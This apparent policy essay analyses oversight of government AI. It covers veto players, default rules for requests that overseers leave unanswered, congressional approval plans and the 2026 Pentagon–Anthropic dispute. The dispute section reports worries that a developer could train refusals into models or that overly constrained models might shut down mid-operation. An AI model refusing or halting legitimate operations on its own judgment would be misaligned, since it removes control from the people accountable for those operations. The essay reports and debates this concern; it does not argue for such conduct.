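Limited notification often does not give legislators enough to oversee a secret programme. Jane Harman, a Democratic representative, was in the Gang of Eight when the Bush administration was monitoring Americans' communications without warrants. Officials assured her that the programme was lawful and told her not to discuss it with anyone, including her staff. According to her account on Balkinization (2008), she felt free to call a former CIA general counsel only after The New York Times revealed the programme, and she then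 learned that it did not comply with the surveillance law.

A leader briefed alone on an AI system would be worse off than Harman, who needed only a lawyer's help, because judging the system requires someone who can interpret its test results, standing instructions and a sample of its logs. Rozenshtein warns that even congressional staff lack the technical expertise to evaluate such systems, so letting leaders consult their current staff would not be enough.

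The covert-action law does not forbid the eight leaders to consult staff. Kathleen Clark writes that congressional leaders have for decades accepted the executive's insistence on excluding staff, even those with high-level security clearances. According to Point of Order's *Kathleen Clark on the "Right to Counsel" in Intelligence Oversight* (2011), she proposes that the intelligence committees adopt rules letting their leaders share such briefings with cleared staff.

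For AI, the eight leaders could share four cleared technical experts. If each expert had the same 1% chance of leaking as a leader, the overall risk would rise from 7.7% to 11.4%. Clark's history suggests that staff are more discreet than the leaders. If each expert's chance of leaking were 0.2%, the overall risk would rise only to 8.5%. The experts would have to work for Congress, since the executive could dismiss its own experts or tell them what to leave out.

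## Gridlock and the partisan use of vetoes and investigations

Expert staff would help members of Congress judge a government AI system, but members can refuse consent or open an investigation for reasons unrelated to the system. Honest caution can also cause gridlock if enough people have to agree.

### Veto players

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. If a rule requires every key-holder to approve, each of them is a veto player. He argues that change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

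Suppose an AI system may pay flood victims up to $3,000 each without a human's approval, and two officials must agree to change this cap. One thinks the ideal cap is $5,000 and the other $8,000, and each will accept any cap closer to their ideal than the present one. The first official would accept anything between $3,000 and $7,000, and the second anything between $3,000 and $13,000, so they can agree on an increase to as much as $7,000. Adding a third official whose ideal is $6,000 would change nothing, because they would accept every cap the other two can agree on. If the third official's ideal were $2,000 instead, they would block any increase. Adding a veto player therefore does the most harm when the newcomer wants something very different from the others.

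Tsebelis tested the theory on labour laws in Western European parliamentary democracies in the 1980s. Governments passed fewer significant laws where coalition parties were further apart. He also pointed out that judges and bureaucrats gain freedom when veto players cannot agree to overrule them. Similarly, if five offices must agree to change an AI system's standing instructions and never do, the engineers who interpret the old instructions could gain power that nobody meant to give them.

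Francis Fukuyama, another political scientist, uses the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many groups can block decisions that the government struggles to act for the public as a whole. In *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014), he argues that American checks and balances became paralysing once the parties polarised and interest groups learned to exploit those checks. In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that Congress passed important laws about as often when different parties held Congress and the presidency as when one party held both, which is evidence against a simple version of Fukuyama's argument. But Mayhew studied 1946 to 1990, when the parties overlapped far more than they do now.

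Adding vetoes over single actions also blocks more legitimate requests. If five people each have a veto and each independently passes 95% of legitimate requests, the chance that a legitimate request survives all five is 0.95⁵, or 77%. With ten vetoes it falls to 60%. For 95% of legitimate requests to survive five vetoes, each person would have to pass 99% of them.

The extra vetoes do catch abuses. If each key-holder wrongly approves 30% of abusive requests, as in the earlier examples, only about 0.2% of them get past all five. But suppose 10 in every 1,000 requests are abusive. Going from one veto to five would stop about three more abuses and block about 175 more legitimate requests, or nearly 60 for each abuse stopped. That ratio might be acceptable for searches of politicians' records, but it would be far too high for flood payments.

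### Vetoes as bargaining chips

This arithmetic treats every wrongful refusal as an honest mistake. But some key-holders will refuse requests they don't object to so they can trade their approval for an unrelated favour. The more urgently the other side needs the action, the more a key-holder can ask for. Strategic refusals therefore fall mostly on important requests, rather than more or less at random as honest mistakes do.

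The most notorious example comes from the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, where one deputy could use the liberum veto to end a session of the Sejm, the parliament, and cancel everything it had passed. Deputies used the veto from 1652 onwards. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which began in 1733, only one Sejm passed any laws. Polish magnates and foreign governments bribed deputies to break up sessions, and Russia and Prussia worked to preserve the veto, which kept their neighbour weak. Poles sometimes got round it by forming confederations, whose assemblies decided by majority. They abolished the veto in 1791, but Russia, Prussia and Austria finished partitioning the country four years later. Foreign armies carried out the partition, but decades without reform had left Poland poorly equipped to resist them.

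Under a unanimity rule, someone who wants to push through an abusive action must corrupt every key-holder, while someone who wants to stop a legitimate action need corrupt only whoever is easiest to corrupt. A foreign government planning to attack the power grid would therefore benefit if five people had to approve the response.

In 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, delayed more than 400 military promotions for months because he wanted the Pentagon to stop paying for service members to travel for abortions. He could not defeat the promotions by himself, but the Senate normally approves them in large batches only if nobody objects. His objection alone forced it to choose between waiting and spending months on individual votes. The Marine Corps went without a confirmed commandant for the first time in more than a century.

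Tuberville argued that the Pentagon had adopted the travel policy without a vote in Congress and that blocking nominations was one of the few ways a senator could respond. But the officers whose careers he held up had not made the policy. He released nearly all of them in December without getting the policy changed, after fellow Republicans turned against him and a committee approved a temporary rule allowing votes in batches. An AI system that sends thousands of requests would be just as vulnerable to a key-holder who refused to approve them in batches.

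Politicians can also disable a board by leaving its seats empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the two remaining members of the National Labor Relations Board could not use the five-member board's powers, which cast doubt on nearly 600 decisions they had made. If an AI commission approved deployments without a quorum, a court might later rule them all unlawful.

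### Partisan investigations and unwelcome ones

An investigation can take up officials' time, damage a president's standing and make agencies afraid to use a lawful system, even though it does not stop anything by itself. In *Investigating the President* (2016), the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler assembled records of congressional investigations from 1898 to 2014. House committees investigated the executive much more under divided government, especially when the parties were more polarised, but the effect was weaker in the Senate. Kriner and Schickler also estimated that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lowered a president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points, which gives the opposition a reason to hold them. Mayhew, however, had found that the most publicised investigations of the postwar decades were about as common under unified government.

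The increase under divided government could mean that the opposition investigates too much, or that the president's own party investigates too little and a change of majority brings the number of hearings closer to what it should have been. The count of hearings alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A partisan motive does not settle whether an investigation is worthwhile. In 2015 Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican House majority leader, boasted on television that a committee investigating the deadly 2012 attack on Americans in Benghazi had hurt Hillary Clinton's poll numbers. Yet the committee's requests for documents had helped to reveal that Clinton used a private email server for official work, which the public had good reason to know. Democrats led the Senate's Watergate inquiry, which was extremely unwelcome to a Republican president, but senators had voted 77–0 to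 set it up.

Investigators' behavior is better evidence. Their oversight is more likely to be honest if they start from a specific allegation, ask only for relevant records, share those records with the minority and would demand the same from a president of their own party. A committee looking into the records request might ask for every search that named an elected official, from either party, over a fixed period. If it asked instead for everything that senior officials had ever typed into the system, it would probably be looking for something embarrassing. AI makes such a demand more tempting because the logs may preserve questions that an official would once have asked a colleague in conversation.

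### Executives that disable their overseers

The executive can abuse its powers against the people who check it. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct within their agencies and report to both the agency's head and Congress. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". The following month he dismissed the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development, a day after that office reported that the administration's freeze on aid was making $8.2 billion in unspent funds harder to oversee.

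Trump's mass dismissal of inspectors general had a precedent. In 1981, Ronald Reagan dismissed those he inherited, though he later rehired several. A new president may reasonably want inspectors of proven competence, but a mass dismissal without individual reasons gives those who remain little idea of what would get them fired, and they may infer that a critical report would.

Also in January 2025, Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance. This left the board with one member and no quorum. An administration can also weaken oversight by withholding money. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports inspectors general across government, and several of their websites went offline. The office later released part of the money.

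Oversight bodies can also weaken without anyone attacking them. The Government Accountability Office found that a Pentagon council on responsible AI held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025, and that only 3 of the department's 10 authorised jobs in that field were filled by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The gap in meetings began before Trump took office, so neglect may explain some of it.

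### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

A major dispute in 2026 over a veto on government AI concerned the company Anthropic. Its terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or enforce them by technical means. The Pentagon raised no security objection at first, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

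That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. The Pentagon replied that it already obeyed the law and that a supplier should not add restrictions beyond it.

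The argument intensified in early December, when Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to let Claude help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration who say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view say it offered an exception for missile defence. A company spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said that every draft of the contract would have allowed such uses.

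Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time for permission to depart from one of the bans. He had earlier described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Rita Lin, the federal trial judge in California who later ruled on the dispute, found no evidence that the company had sought to restrict operations in any way beyond its usage policies.

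A written exception for missile defence would cause no delay during an attack, whereas a required phone call would make the response depend on Anthropic's approval. If getting an answer takes 30 minutes on average, as assumed earlier, there would be only a 28% chance of getting one within 10 minutes. If Michael's account is right, he had good reason to object. A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

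The January raid that captured Venezuela's president worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An Anthropic employee asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military was using Claude, about the model's role in the raid. A Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having expressed concern, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

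Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and told him that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the bans. Judge Lin later observed that these threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

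Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

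### Two rulings on two laws

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts, and the Pentagon's case changed during the litigation. In his memo justifying the decision, Michael had warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could do neither once the military had deployed a model. The government then argued that the company could build its own moral and political judgements into the next version without telling anyone. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

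The argument that a developer could train refusals into future models is stronger than the one about a remote switch. The Pentagon will want new models, and a trained refusal in one of them could stop an operation as surely as an unanswered phone call. But this risk applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each version before using it.

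Judge Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. That designation relied on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon could still buy AI from another company. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

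On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1. That designation rested on a 2018 law that defines risk more broadly, covering "any person" who might "manipulate" a product to deny its use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority also found no retaliation, because in its view the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety.

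Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby verbs such as "sabotage" and concluded that it required deliberate deception. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

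The rulings conflict only in part. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the judges disagreed about why the government had acted. Anthropic relied on that disagreement when it asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It also argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, Bot Mutiny reports. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

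### A company's veto and a public one

A supplier is a veto player, in Tsebelis's sense, only if the government cannot do without it. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which suggests that Anthropic was setting terms for its own product rather than trying to control the military. But switching would have been difficult, because in February Claude was one of the few models available for classified work. A supplier's terms become much more like a veto if it has the only suitable model or if every other supplier insists on the same ban. The government can protect itself by keeping several suppliers, which Forethought recommends for military AI anyway.

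Hegseth's strongest political point was that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the country defends itself. That objection does not apply to a limit set by Congress. Neither court decided whether Congress could ban a use of AI or require a judge's approval for it. If Congress did either, the Pentagon's own "all lawful uses" clause would incorporate the limit. Albergotti quoted a Lawfare article's complaint that a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive were settling by "bilateral haggling" what Congress should have decided.

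The objection about time, by contrast, applies to anyone. A judge or senator who had to answer the phone during a missile attack would face the same problem as Amodei.

The dispute also shows what can happen to people who refuse. Anthropic had lawyers, money and other customers, but it waited almost six months for a final ruling from a trial court and then lost in another court a month later. An official who refused to approve the records request would have far fewer resources. Officials may describe even a limit they had accepted for months as an attempt to seize command, as this dispute shows, but one dispute with one company can't show how often an executive would retaliate against a public key-holder.

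### Limiting the misuse of vetoes

Congress could list the acceptable grounds for a refusal, such as weak evidence or too broad a search, and require key-holders to give their reasons in writing. It could also let a court set aside a refusal made on any other ground. A key-holder who wanted an unrelated favour would then have to invent a plausible objection. Publicity alone would do less to prevent such refusals. Senate rules already require senators to disclose their holds, and Tuberville was open about his.

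A requirement to give reasons also works only if someone is willing to test them. Judge Lin struck down a designation made under a law that required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to explain himself to Congress. She looked for evidence of which measures he had considered and found none. The D.C. Circuit's majority, applying the other law, accepted his preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude.

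A hold that expires gives its holder less bargaining power. Britain's House of Lords could once reject bills outright, but since 1949 it has been able to delay most of them for only about a year. Similarly, one key-holder might be able to hold up a flood payment for a day, but would need a colleague's support to extend the hold. A lone dissenter could still raise the alarm, but an official facing an unreasonable demand could wait for the hold to expire. This would not work for the grid request, which is too urgent to wait.

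Letting a majority override a refusal removes most of a single holdout's power. If any one of five key-holders can block a request, and each refuses 5% of legitimate ones, together they block 23%. If three of the five can override the others, they block only about 0.1%. But the override also raises the share of abusive requests that get through from about 0.2% to 16%.

That drawback would be greater still if the majority belonged to the president's party and voted together. For politically sensitive actions, the rule could require at least one vote from the other party for an override, though this would restore some of the opposition's bargaining power. If a judge refuses the records request, a higher court should be able to reverse that decision on appeal, but politicians should not be able to override it.

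It also helps to choose key-holders who have little to trade. A senator deals with the executive on hundreds of matters and can hold up a promotion or an AI approval to win concessions on any of them. A judge has no legitimate way to ask for a change in abortion policy in return for authorizing a search.

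## What happens when overseers do not answer

A key-holder can stop a request without refusing it, by never replying. Requiring written reasons for refusals doesn't help, because there is no refusal to explain. Overseers often fail to reply without meaning any harm, because they are ill, on holiday or busy with other work. Every approval procedure therefore needs a default rule for requests that overseers do not answer in time.

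### Four default rules

- **Silence refuses.** Nothing happens until someone approves. A judge who never reads a warrant application has in effect turned it down.
- **Silence approves.** The action goes ahead after a deadline unless the overseers object. Large American arms sales work this way.
- **Silence approves for a limited time.** The action can start or continue, but it has to stop if the overseers have not approved it by a set date. Somin's plan for presidential emergencies, which EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises, combines short expiry periods with congressional approval.
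- **Silence passes the request to someone else.** If the Senate has not confirmed a district's chief federal prosecutor within 120 days of the attorney general naming an interim one, the district's judges may choose a replacement.

Passing a request on makes an answer more likely but does not guarantee one. If each person has an 86% chance of answering within an hour, as in the earlier examples, the chance that three in a row fail to answer in time is only about 0.27%, but the procedure still needs a rule for that case. It also matters who receives the request. In July 2025, the federal judges in New Jersey appointed Desiree Grace as the state's chief federal prosecutor, and the attorney general dismissed her the same day.

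### When silence should approve

Let a be the chance that an unanswered request is abusive, V the value of a legitimate action and H the harm of an abusive one. If silence counts as refusal, the public gets neither the value nor the harm. If silence counts as approval, the public gains V with probability 1 − a and suffers H with probability a. Treating silence as approval is therefore better when (1 − a)V is greater than aH.

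Suppose the chance of abuse, a, is 1% and the value of a legitimate action, V, is 1, so the expected gain is 0.99. If the harm from abuse, H, is 50, the expected harm is 0.5 and silence should count as approval. If H is 500, the expected harm is 5 and silence should count as refusal. The highest tolerable chance of abuse is V/(V + H), which is about 2% when H is 50 and 0.2% when H is 500.

V should include only the value that would be lost by waiting. If an action would be just as useful next week, the overseers can still approve it then, so little is lost if their silence today counts as a refusal.

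Temporary approval can pass the test when permanent approval fails it. Suppose H is 500, but the overseers can stop the action after a day, when it has produced half its value and done 5% of its possible harm. The expected gain is then about 0.5 and the expected harm 0.25, so a request that gets no answer should be approved for a day. This depends on the harm building up slowly.

### How people can exploit the default

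The test uses a, the chance that an unanswered request is abusive, which may be very different from the chance among all requests. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 requests a month, 10 of them abusive, and the overseers miss 10% at random. About 100 go unanswered, and one of those is abusive, so a is 1%. If officials instead send all 10 abusive requests at night, when nobody replies, about 109 go unanswered and a rises to 9%. Silence should then count as refusal even when H is only 50.

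Officials can also hide a harmful request among trivial ones. If they send one abusive request with an H of 500 alongside 999 harmless ones, the average chance of abuse is 0.1%, which is low enough that the whole batch would be approved if the overseers did not answer. The law should therefore set the default separately for each type of action. It could also pause the deadline for answering once the overseers have received as many requests as they can read in a day, so that an agency would gain nothing by sending thousands.

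Overseers have their own reasons to stay silent. If silence counts as approval, a legislator can let a risky action go ahead and criticise it later if it goes badly. If silence counts as refusal, they can block a legitimate request without casting a vote. Overseers are most tempted to avoid contentious requests, so the unanswered ones will probably include disproportionately many doubtful cases, which again raises *a*.

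### Arms sales

The president must notify Congress before completing a large arms sale to a foreign government, and can go ahead after 30 calendar days unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. The wait is 15 days for NATO members and five other partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). Days when Congress is in recess count toward the wait.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval. The president can veto the resolution, so a sale can go ahead even when a majority objects. In 1986 both houses voted to stop a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, the Senate by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him, at 66 to 34. He did drop the Stinger missiles from the sale in response to the objections.

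In May 2019 the first Trump administration announced 22 arms transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates at once, and declared an emergency that removed the waiting period. Senate rules allow up to 10 hours of debate on each resolution against a sale, so debating all 22 separately could have taken 220 hours, but the Senate passed 20 of them together. The House passed only three, 54 days after the announcement, and Trump vetoed them. The House vote would have missed the normal deadline, though the House might have moved faster if that deadline had applied.

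Administrations of both parties have used the emergency waiver. The Biden administration invoked it for sales to Ukraine and Israel. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used it for a sale of nearly $660 million to Israel, and two weeks later the State Department waived review of at least $16.5 billion in sales to three Arab states, Responsible Statecraft reported. More than three weeks into a ceasefire, Rubio waived review again for $8.6 billion in sales, according to Reuters' *US bypasses Congress for $8.6b arms sales to ME allies* (2026).

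Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to a use of the waiver that he said covered more than $25 billion. In the committee Democrats' *Meeks Calls Out Trump Admin for Abusing Emergency Authorities to Bypass Congress*, he said that only one of the cases included weapons ready for immediate export. Meeks is a partisan critic, but a buyer of weapons that haven't been built yet can usually wait 30 days. A country at risk of attack may still have good reason to want a firm contract quickly.

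Congress has had more influence through an informal practice. The State Department tells the two foreign affairs committees about a planned sale 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, and generally doesn't proceed if a member places a hold on it. But the department can lawfully ignore a hold. The Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight* reports that the president ignored one Meeks had placed on arms for the United Arab Emirates.

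If Congress modeled a law on government AI after the arms-sale law, it would learn about each deployment and might win some changes, but it could rarely stop a deployment.

### Drug trials

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar deadline but much more control. A company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. It can also halt a trial that has already begun.

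A hold reverses the default. Once the company has fully answered the FDA's objections, the agency has 30 days to reply, but the trial stays stopped until it does, even past the deadline. The default also changes for trials that use an exception from the normal requirement of informed consent. These need the FDA's written permission before they start, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. This fits the test above, because a mistake does more harm when the patients had no chance to refuse.

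Few applications seem to go through unread. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* examined 739 applications to test plant-based drugs. The FDA cleared 69% of the cancer applications and 58% of the others in its initial 30-day review. About a quarter of each group ended in a hold or a withdrawal. These drugs may not be typical, but the figures suggest that the deadline mostly makes reviewers decide.

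One commenter on the rules recommended that most holds take effect only after a company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA defended its procedures in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations Part 3*, saying that reviewers have little time to decide. When an action is approved unless overseers object, they need a quick way to object, because an objection that took months to take effect would come after the action.

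The deadline can also move delay to an earlier stage. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, a senior official at the agency, writes that companies afraid of a hold routinely submit more data than necessary, which slows them down. A government agency that wanted to get an AI system past its overseers might deliberately submit too much, and AI makes long documents easy to produce. The overseers would need the power to reject an unreadable application and restart the deadline.

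The FDA has expert staff whose main job is to read such applications, and applicants cannot fire them. Approval by silence would be much riskier if the overseers lacked either advantage.

### German troops abroad

Germany uses different defaults for different military missions. The Parliamentary Participation Act (Bundestag, 2005) requires the consent of the Bundestag, the country's elected parliament, before armed forces deploy abroad. The government's request must state the mission's purpose, area, legal basis, maximum number of soldiers, capabilities, duration and cost. Members can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. Planning needs no consent, and neither does humanitarian aid if soldiers carry weapons only for self-defence and the government does not expect them to be drawn into fighting.

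Normally, a mission cannot go ahead if the Bundestag does not answer. A minor mission, such as sending a small reconnaissance team, counts as approved after seven days unless one parliamentary group or 5% of the members ask for the Bundestag to take up the matter. Such a request doesn't block the mission, but it does require the whole Bundestag to decide.

The German government can send troops before the Bundestag approves if danger is imminent, or if a public debate would endanger the people being rescued. It must inform the Bundestag before and during the mission, ask for approval without delay, and end the mission if the Bundestag refuses. The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent to any mission later.

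If the government asks to extend a mission under the normal procedure, the mission stays approved until two sitting days after members of the Bundestag receive the request. Counting only sitting days prevents the government from using a recess to get a permanent extension, as an American president could with an arms sale. But soldiers may stay in place for weeks on a temporary approval while the Bundestag is away.

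Later approval and recall only work while an action is still under way, and many AI actions would end in less than a day. In February 2011 German forces flew civilians out of Libya in a single day. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government had to inform the Bundestag about the mission but didn't need its approval once the mission was over.

German chancellors usually have a majority in the Bundestag, so its leaders have less reason to stall than the leaders of a hostile Congress. Even so, Klein reports in *New Conscription Bill* that a draft German conscription law set parliament a deadline so that parliament could not block the government through inaction.

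### O'Keefe's plan for congressional approval

O'Keefe would apply the strictest default to the most dangerous uses of government AI. Congress would have to approve each deployment before an agency could begin it, so if Congress did not respond, the deployment would remain prohibited. At present, an agency can often expand its use of AI without asking Congress. An article in Lawfare argues that loose terms in a purchase contract can widen the permitted uses without public notice or congressional debate.

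O'Keefe compares his plan to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate doesn't vote on every government employee, partly because one employee can do only limited harm. If a single AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

He also thinks Congress cannot write rules for every situation in advance, so a system that merely obeyed the law could still exploit gaps in it. Congress could more easily judge one proposed system, including how it behaves in legal and moral grey areas, much as senators judge a nominee's record and character.

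Congress would first list the "Protected Use Cases", which might include military deployments inside the country, criminal investigations, prosecutions and domestic intelligence. O'Keefe models the ban on the Posse Comitatus Act, which keeps the regular military out of domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it.

The law would approve in advance any class of system that seems unlikely to threaten liberty, such as narrow AI built for a limited task. It would also approve testing and development in advance, because agencies cannot propose a well-specified system without building it first. Congress would fund prototypes generously so that companies would take part despite the risk of Congress rejecting the result. It would have to define "testing" carefully to stop agencies from running a real system under that name.

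The executive would brief the relevant committees during development, then submit a report that describes the models, safeguards and test results and states who may use the system and for what. After negotiations, Congress would approve the deployment by ordinary legislation. The law could set an expiry date or reporting duties, and could end the approval automatically if an agency dropped a safeguard. It could let engineers fix security flaws without a new vote but forbid them to adapt the system to riskier uses. Congress could also start with a small deployment and expand it as confidence grew.

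Federal employees who wilfully broke the ban, and companies that wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A similar law, the Antideficiency Act, forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has appropriated.

To judge the proposals, Congress would create a Congressional AI Research Office. The majority and minority parties would each have their own experts, alongside shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. The office would have secure computers and staff with security clearances to work on classified systems. It would also check tests run by the executive or outsiders and let members try prototypes. It could also supply the technical help that congressional leaders lack when they receive secret briefings.

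### Would Congress ever say yes?

O'Keefe answers the worry about gridlock by arguing that an AI transformation of the executive would almost certainly be disastrous without more aggressive congressional oversight. He adds that Congress has made decisions this detailed before. Early Congresses set exact troop numbers and daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. But he concedes that new experts alone are unlikely to wake Congress "from its current slumber".

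This is a good argument for giving Congress the power, but it does little to show that Congress would use it in time. The precedents concern spending, and much of the government shuts down if Congress passes no spending bills. Nothing comparable would happen if Congress ignored a proposed AI system.

The test above gives O'Keefe a better defence. If Congress never votes, human investigators and prosecutors keep working, so V is only the improvement that AI would have brought. H is very large, because a government could use such a system to persecute its opponents. But the loss from Congress's silence will grow as AI gets better at this work and criminals use it more.

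His default also avoids the main weakness of the arms-sale law, under which a president can veto a resolution against a sale and then needs only 34 senators to sustain the veto. If Congress fails to approve an AI system, the president has nothing to veto. The danger is that 41 senators could keep a useful system out of service, because the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill.

Congress could reduce that danger by guaranteeing a vote, using the arms-sale law as a model. In the Senate, the committee has 10 days to report on a resolution against a sale. If it doesn't, any senator who supports the resolution can move to take it away from the committee, and the Senate then debates it for at most 10 hours, without amendments. Under the same procedure for AI approvals, a simple majority could decide, and a proposal would still be refused if Congress did not act. Congress and the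 executive would have to settle any changes before the formal submission, as happens in Germany. Either house could still undo the guarantee by changing its own rules.

The plan would face a hard test almost immediately. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 under a Republican president. *What a Democratic Congress is Likely to do on Foreign Policy* (Milaninia, Heller and Terry, 2026) covers what they may do about the Iran war and tariffs. Democrats might refuse every system the administration proposed. President Trump could also veto the ban, and without the ban there would be nothing to approve.

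Both parties have worried about such systems, though. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Anthropic Deadlock Demands Thorough Checks on AI Use* describes a letter in which House Republican leaders asked whether the IRS under President Biden was using AI to monitor Americans' bank accounts. A ban that took effect after the next presidential election might win more support, because neither party would know which party's president it would restrain.

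### Defaults for the three requests

If the key-holders do not answer, the grid request should be approved for a limited time. The override proposed earlier already works this way, since the duty officer can disconnect equipment at once but loses that power after six hours without approval. If fewer than two of the five key-holders have answered after an hour or two, the phones are probably down. A real attack could cause that, but so could someone trying to stop the key-holders from objecting. The request should then go to named substitutes at another site with separate communications, well before the six hours run out.

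If overseers do not answer the flood request, the rescue teams should count as approved almost immediately and ordinary payments after a day, up to a spending cap. If a corrupt payment does five times as much harm as an honest one does good, approving unanswered requests is better than refusing them as long as fewer than one in six is abusive. Payments above the cap should go to a second official.

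Such a rule would have changed the response to the Texas floods, where unanswered requests could not go ahead. If Noem really reviewed every contract within 24 hours, as her spokeswoman said, she would have lost no control by letting requests go ahead when she hadn't answered by then. The 24 hours would have to start when FEMA sent the request, not when it reached her. The FDA avoids disputes about the starting time by telling each company in writing when it received the application.

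If overseers do not answer the records request, it should be refused. The search can wait, so V is small, and nobody can undo what an official learns from it, so H is large. If V is 0.1 and H is 500, unanswered requests should be approved only if fewer than about one in 5,000 of them is abusive. Refusing unanswered requests would also mean that officials gain nothing by sending them at night or by the thousand, when overseers are less able to answer.

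A judge who never answered a request could shield a politician who had committed a crime. The request should therefore pass after, say, ten days to another judge chosen at random, and never to an official whom the president can dismiss. This should apply even if Congress had approved the search system under O'Keefe's plan, because Congress would not have judged the people whose names an official later types into it.

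## Who is responsible when several officials approve

If five officials together approve a search that turns out to be an abuse, each can blame the other four, whereas if one judge approves it, everyone can see who let it through. In *Federalist 70*, Hamilton wrote that one of the weightiest objections to dividing executive power is that it "tends to conceal faults, and destroy responsibility".

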